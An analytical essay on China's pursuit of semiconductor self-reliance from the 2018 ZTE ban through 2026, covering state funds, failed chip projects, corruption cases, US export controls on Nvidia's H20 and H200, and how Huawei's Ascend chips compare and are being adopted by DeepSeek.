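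Ju proposed a tax to push phone makers to use Chinese chips. Companies that used them in 20 to 30 percent of their phones would pay 20 percent, and the rate would rise in steps to 400 percent for those below 5 percent. If the tax applied to the price, a 5,000-yuan phone from a maker that used no Chinese chips would cost 25,000 yuan. Phones with Chinese chips would probably be worse and might have to sell below cost, so the state would guarantee their makers a 10 percent profit. Ju wanted to spend 2 trillion yuan a year for ten years on the wider programme, and expected it to add one percentage point to economic growth.

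A 30 percent share would solve the problem of volume. It would also bring back Wu's problem in a stronger form, because a phone maker with a guaranteed profit has little reason to press its chip supplier for a better or cheaper product. Ju said that SMIC could not advance beyond its 14-nanometre process because it had no market for anything better. (Smaller numbers of nanometres denote more advanced processes.) But more orders from Chinese phone makers would not make chip-making machines any easier to buy. Three American companies had more than 55 percent of the market for the main machines in 2017, and Tokyo Electron and ASML had another 38 percent, according to the South China Morning Post column.

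Jay Huang, a chip investor and former managing director of Intel China, thought complete self-sufficiency was the wrong aim. In *Full semi-conductor self-sufficiency unnecessary*, a May 2018 interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, he said countries should make what they are good at and depend on one another for the rest. He nevertheless called the ban on ZTE good for China's industry, which was catching up in chip design but remained far behind in equipment and materials. Huang's principle is sound as economics, but if China followed only that principle, it would keep importing equipment and materials, where a foreign government could do the most damage by stopping sales. China would also need something like Li Guojie's sorting of imports by urgency.

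Investment in 2018 did not follow this order of urgency. Yin Zhiyao, who ran the equipment maker AMEC, said in November that year that 90 percent of investment was going into chip production lines and less than 5 percent into equipment and materials. In China Electronics News' *IC设备业面对新挑战* (2018), he recommended 20 percent for design, 60 percent for manufacturing and 20 percent for equipment and materials. Yin stood to gain from this change, but he also reported that some projects were running late because people and technology had not kept up with the investment.

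### What happened in Wuhan

Hongxin (HSMC) became the best-known of the failed projects. It was founded in Wuhan in late 2017 with local government backing, and planned to spend 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) on a foundry for 14- and 7-nanometre chips. SMIC, by far the most experienced foundry in mainland China, had only just mastered 28 nanometres by 2018, according to Caixin Global.

In November 2019 a court suspended Hongxin's right to use its land because of a dispute with an engineering contractor. According to a local government report in July 2020, the project was 112.3 billion yuan short, so it had secured only about 12 percent of its budget. The district government took control in November 2020, and the company dismissed its remaining staff early in 2021. It was one of six multibillion-dollar chip projects that failed between 2019 and 2021.

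Hongxin closely fits Wu's warning about local governments. Local officials backed a company whose plans far exceeded its money and experience, and then had to take it over. National officials are somewhat less to blame, because Hongxin never qualified for central government support, as it had not completed its land purchases or environmental reports. The ban on ZTE cannot have inspired the project, which was several months older, though the enthusiasm that followed may have made it harder to stop. Hongxin's collapse is weak evidence about whether a properly financed Chinese foundry could have made 7-nanometre chips, because the company ran out of money before it could show whether its engineering worked.

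### The corruption cases

The central government set up its own fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Big Fund), in 2014, and a separate company, Sino IC Capital, managed the money. On 30 July 2022 the Communist Party's discipline commission announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu of Sino IC Capital, who was also the fund's president, according to TechNode's *China's investigation into semiconductor Big Fund continues* (2022). By then the authorities were investigating at least three senior executives, according to South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* reported that Ding and Lu Jun, another former head, were still awaiting trial in early 2026.

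The plan had thus included a specialist manager since 2013, but the fund still got into trouble. Wu had also wanted managers to be independent of officials and personally liable for losses. How far the cases support the rest of his argument depends on what the executives did. If they took bribes to invest in weak companies, corruption made the programme less effective. If they enriched themselves on sound investments, the public lost money but the chip industry may have lost little. It is hard to tell which happened until there are verdicts.

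In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, a death sentence with a two-year reprieve for corruption and embezzlement. Zhao had hoped to build chip companies from scratch, but concluded this would cost too much and expose them to far stronger foreign rivals. So he bought two Shanghai chip design firms, Spreadtrum and RDA, for about $2.7 billion. In Caixin Global he compared this to "buying the bridgehead on the opposite bank of the river". Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, largely on borrowed money. It then defaulted on its bonds, entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2021 and came out a year later with new owners.

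Zhao embezzled more than 470 million yuan, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). That was less than 0.2 percent of Unigroup's assets at their peak. Debt brought the group down, and lenders had probably been generous because Tsinghua University owned a majority of it. Unigroup is therefore better evidence for Wu's point about soft budgets than for his point about honesty.

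The programme may not have failed entirely. Three Chinese companies were among the world's 20 largest makers of chip equipment in 2025, up from one in 2022, according to a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net that cnyes' *三家中國半導體裝置企業躋身全球前20* reproduces from Nikkei Asia. Naura rose from eighth to fifth, and Yin's AMEC entered at thirteenth. State money may have helped, but so did the tighter US controls of 2022, which gave Chinese foundries a strong reason to try Chinese machines. Progress looks much worse against the official targets. The government wanted China to make 70 percent of its chips by 2025, according to China Policy's *trade war fuels overheating semiconductor industry*. Jamestown Foundation's *Semiconductor Scandal a Concerning Backdrop to Xi's Pursuit of Core Technologies* quotes a forecast of about 19.4 percent from the research firm IC Insights.

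The Big Fund has since moved some way towards Wu's position. In early 2026 it was selling shares in several of its companies, including Telink and the loss-making chip designer Anlogic. China Policy reported that investors expected the fund's newest phase to be more cautious and to concentrate on chokepoints such as equipment and materials. But the state still planned to spend heavily. On 6 March, Zheng Shanjie, the head of the state planning commission, promised hundreds of billions of yuan, possibly as much as a trillion, for chips, commercial satellites, computing power and other key technologies. He put chips first, according to Caixin's *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026).

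## From the 2018 debate to the choice of AI chips

Much of what the Chinese government has done for the chip industry since April 2018 began before the ban on ZTE. The Big Fund dates from September 2014, and its first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, with its 70 percent target for domestic production, followed in May 2015. The fund's second phase opened in October 2019 with 204 billion yuan. The debate can explain very little of that sum, because Bloomberg had reported in early March 2018, six weeks before the ban, that the fund was trying to raise up to 200 billion.

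China also gave chip factories tax breaks before the ban and extended them afterwards. On 28 March 2018, less than three weeks before the ban, the finance ministry exempted new chip factories from corporate income tax for five years and halved the tax for another five, provided they met conditions on technology or investment. In August 2020 the State Council extended the full exemption to ten years for factories with 28-nanometre or finer processes. By then Huawei had been under US controls for more than a year, so it is hard to tell whether the ZTE ban or those controls prompted the extension.

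The STAR Market, a new stock market in Shanghai, is more plausibly a result of the events of 2018. Xi announced it that November, and it opened in July 2019. It accepted technology companies that had not yet made a profit, which helped chip firms because most private investors had avoided them. SMIC raised more than 46 billion yuan there in July 2020. The five-year plan of March 2021 made technological self-reliance a "strategic support" for national development. The party's proposals of October 2025 for the next plan called for "extraordinary measures" in chips and several other fields. Xi had called for self-reliance since 2013, so the plans gave an existing doctrine higher priority.

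### The sale of DeePhi

In July 2018, three months after the ban, the American company Xilinx announced that it was buying DeePhi (深鉴科技), one of China's best-known AI chip startups, and the government allowed the sale. Xilinx dominated the market for FPGAs, chips that a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. DeePhi, a two-year-old Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University, made AI models run efficiently on such chips. Chinese internet users were indignant. They counted DeePhi with Cambricon and Horizon Robotics as the "Big Three" of Chinese AI chips, and some complained that the United States had "deposed" one of them.

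Ding's *The Acquisition of a Chinese AI Chip Startup* summarised two Chinese articles on the sale. In one, from the news site Guancha, the author argued that the state was right not to intervene. He or she saw DeePhi as one startup among many and expected specialised chips such as Cambricon's to replace FPGAs eventually. DeePhi had also built its products on Xilinx's technology from the start, so in the author's view the sale neither threatened national security nor handed the industry to foreign capital. Ding doubted that DeePhi and FPGAs mattered so little.

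DeePhi's dependence on Xilinx is the best of these reasons, because if the state had blocked the sale, the company would have kept its Chinese owners but still needed American chips. The second article, from a financial news agency, treated the sale as a symptom of wider problems among China's AI chip startups. It said that there were hundreds of them, which spread talent and money too thinly, and that they had too little contact with customers and often just adapted foreign designs. Blocking the sale would not have provided the customers that such a startup needs.

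Commentators gave these reasons, but there may be a simpler legal explanation. Chinese merger review applied only if at least two of the companies each had sales in China above 400 million yuan, which a two-year-old startup is unlikely to have reached. Regulators could obstruct deals they did review. The following week, Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because it had not received Chinese approval in time.

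### US controls and Lu Feng's argument

US controls after 2018 changed what Chinese companies bought far more than the ban on ZTE had. In May 2019, BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, which required suppliers to get a licence to sell it American technology. A year later, BIS extended the licence requirement to foreign foundries that used American equipment to make Huawei's designs, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. This left HiSilicon, which had seemed to protect Huawei in 2018, without a foundry for its most advanced designs.

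In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of the most powerful AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) and of equipment for making advanced chips to China as a whole. Chinese buyers could not lift the restrictions by settling, as ZTE had, because the new rules applied regardless of what a buyer had done. In May 2024 the Big Fund opened its third phase with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases combined.

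In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States* (2023), Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, argued that the US controls could get China's chip companies to buy from one another, which China's own policy had failed to do. Lu noted that China had companies in almost every part of the chip business, but they mostly traded with foreigners. SMIC once got most of its orders from abroad because Chinese designers thought its technology was too old. When AMEC produced China's first etching machines, mainland factories would not buy them, and the company had to establish itself by selling to Taiwan. Chinese chipmakers began to order domestic equipment and materials in earnest only after the US sanctions.

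Lu wrote that the state had issued chip policies every few years since 2000, but had supported separate projects and measured them against the best foreign technology. He wanted it to build one production line at 28 nanometres without any input that a foreign government could cut off. Chinese factories would first replace American machines with Chinese, Japanese, Korean and European ones, and later replace the remaining foreign machines. Each supplier would then improve by working with its customers, and the industry could move on to 14 nanometres. Hu Weiwu and Li Guojie had described the same loop between use and improvement, and US sanctions now pushed reluctant customers to be the first to buy.

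AMEC's early difficulties and the rise of Chinese equipment makers since 2022 both support Lu's view. But sanctions can also discourage Chinese companies from working with each other. Lu himself reported that SMIC was afraid to take orders from Huawei because the United States might cut off SMIC's equipment supply.

Lu's plan is also less useful for AI, because AI accelerators need advanced processes. Lu argued that processes finer than 10 nanometres made up only 2 percent of the world's chip capacity in 2021, and that a country dominating the older processes could retaliate by withholding them. He also overestimated China's power as a customer when he wrote that Nvidia earned more than 70 percent of its revenue there. Nvidia reported about 21 percent for the financial year that ended in January 2023.

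### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with fast memory but computing power low enough to stay within the US rules. The US government nevertheless told Nvidia in April 2025 it needed a licence to sell the chip, and in July promised to grant one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August, Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue.

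Lutnick's reasoning was close to what self-reliance advocates had warned about since 2018, and Beijing soon began to discourage purchases. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. Bloomberg reported that officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025.

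The H200 was a more tempting offer than the H20 because it is almost seven times as fast. Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications individually. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change. He argued that the controls had forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

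By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), citing Bloomberg's account of US export data, reported that some approved buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies accused of helping the Chinese military.

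Deliveries were negligible at first, according to Levi Li's mid-July article *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). That month, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, the developer of China's best-known open AI models, that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s. The companies were to use them for training models and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. These details come from The Information, as cited by Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). If they are accurate, Beijing was roughly following Li Guojie's 2018 recommendation to import where China had no good substitute and leave the rest to domestic suppliers.

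The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

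Two unnamed people gave Reuters the figure of 600,000, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be 96,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either the 600,000 figure is too high, or Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters or has not yet recorded them as sold.

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they were getting. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

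The usual explanation is that Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. This is based on anonymous sources and the pattern of approvals, because the ministries responsible for industry and planning did not answer Reuters' questions. Companies deciding individually would probably have bought the H200s. Under the restrictions, they pay higher prices and use slower chips, while the security benefit goes largely to the country as a whole.

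On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Two days later a US rule on renting chips abroad took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop buyers from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores 989 × 16,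 or 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, less than one percent of the 100,000 chips the United States had licensed for a single company. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### How many Ascend chips replace an H200?

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. The table compares Nvidia's published specifications for the H200 with those that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, presented in September 2025. The 910C was then Huawei's best chip on sale, and the two versions of the 950 were still planned for 2026. Computing speed largely determines how fast a chip can train a model or process a long prompt. Memory bandwidth matters more when a model generates its answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

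| | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 800 | – | – |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Chips needed to match one H200 in speed | 1 | 1.24 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Chips needed to match one H200 in bandwidth | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

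It takes about two of the newer chips to match an H200 in speed, but between 1.2 and 3 to match its memory bandwidth, depending on the model. Huawei intended the cheaper 950PR mainly for processing prompts, where its slow memory matters less, and the 950DT for training and generating answers.

Specifications give peak speeds, and a chip gets near its peak only with good software. Nvidia's CUDA programming tools have been in use for almost twenty years, and a company that switches to Ascend has to rewrite and retest working code. Using more chips also requires more connections between them, and a large training job can lose a lot of time waiting for data to cross those connections. The extra chips are also likely to use more electricity. It takes 1.5 Ascend 910Cs to match the bandwidth of one H200, which draws up to 700 watts. To use no more power than the H200, each 910C would have to stay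 below 467 watts, which is unlikely for a chip made with an older process.

The count also doesn't measure how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 463,000 H200s in speed and 381,000 in bandwidth. By Reuters' figure, the chips waiting in Hong Kong could together outperform all the accelerators Huawei had delivered in those six months. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, the analysts Shan and Patel (2026) think that only a fraction of the 950's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, and that Huawei therefore sells the chip in many weaker variants. If they are right, some of the chips that customers receive are weaker than the table indicates.

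### Market shares and DeepSeek's move to Huawei

Chinese chips have nevertheless taken a large part of the market. IDC put Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI accelerators at 34 percent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 percent. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the same figures. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Those five Chinese makers add up to 47 percent, and IDC tracks six smaller ones, so the total above half that Levi Li reported in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) is plausible. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described Chinese companies as overtaking Nvidia at home, which was true of the group but not of Huawei alone.

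In 2022, Ju Jiandong thought Chinese technology would need a punitive tax to gain 30 percent of the home market. Chinese companies passed that level in AI accelerators without one, largely because Nvidia could not supply its best chips. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent in a year, to 678,000, which implies a drop of about 530,000. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000, by at most 270,000. IDC counts fast and slow chips alike and does not specify which Nvidia products it includes. Few of the Nvidia chips can have been H200s, since hardly any H200s had arrived by July.

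DeepSeek's experience in 2026 is better evidence of the quality of Chinese chips than their market shares are. In June a Huawei-led team reportedly used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train, or refine, an existing DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributed this claim to the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) noted that Chinese chipmakers had done well in inference but were struggling with training, which is far more complex.

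On 1 December, DeepSeek reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling a substantial part of its commercial inference traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then arrived at roughly 138 tokens per second. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes that most of the input had been cached, so the chips did not have to process it afresh. The figures show that the system works for paying customers, but they don't include the number of chips or their cost, so they can't show whether it is cheaper than Nvidia's.

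DeepSeek also released the code behind this service for anyone to use. This addresses the complaint at the 2018 seminar that nobody would be the first to adapt software to a Chinese processor, because the next company to try Ascend can start from code that a demanding customer has already tested. DeepSeek's incentive to adapt its software came largely from the US controls, which kept it from freely buying the Nvidia chips it wanted.

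Training a leading model from scratch on Huawei chips would be a harder test. DeepSeek plans to do this with its next model, V5, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the training to happen in 2027. Chinese officials also told DeepSeek and other companies in July that they could apply for Nvidia's H200s, and the code DeepSeek released in December runs on both Huawei's chips and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.
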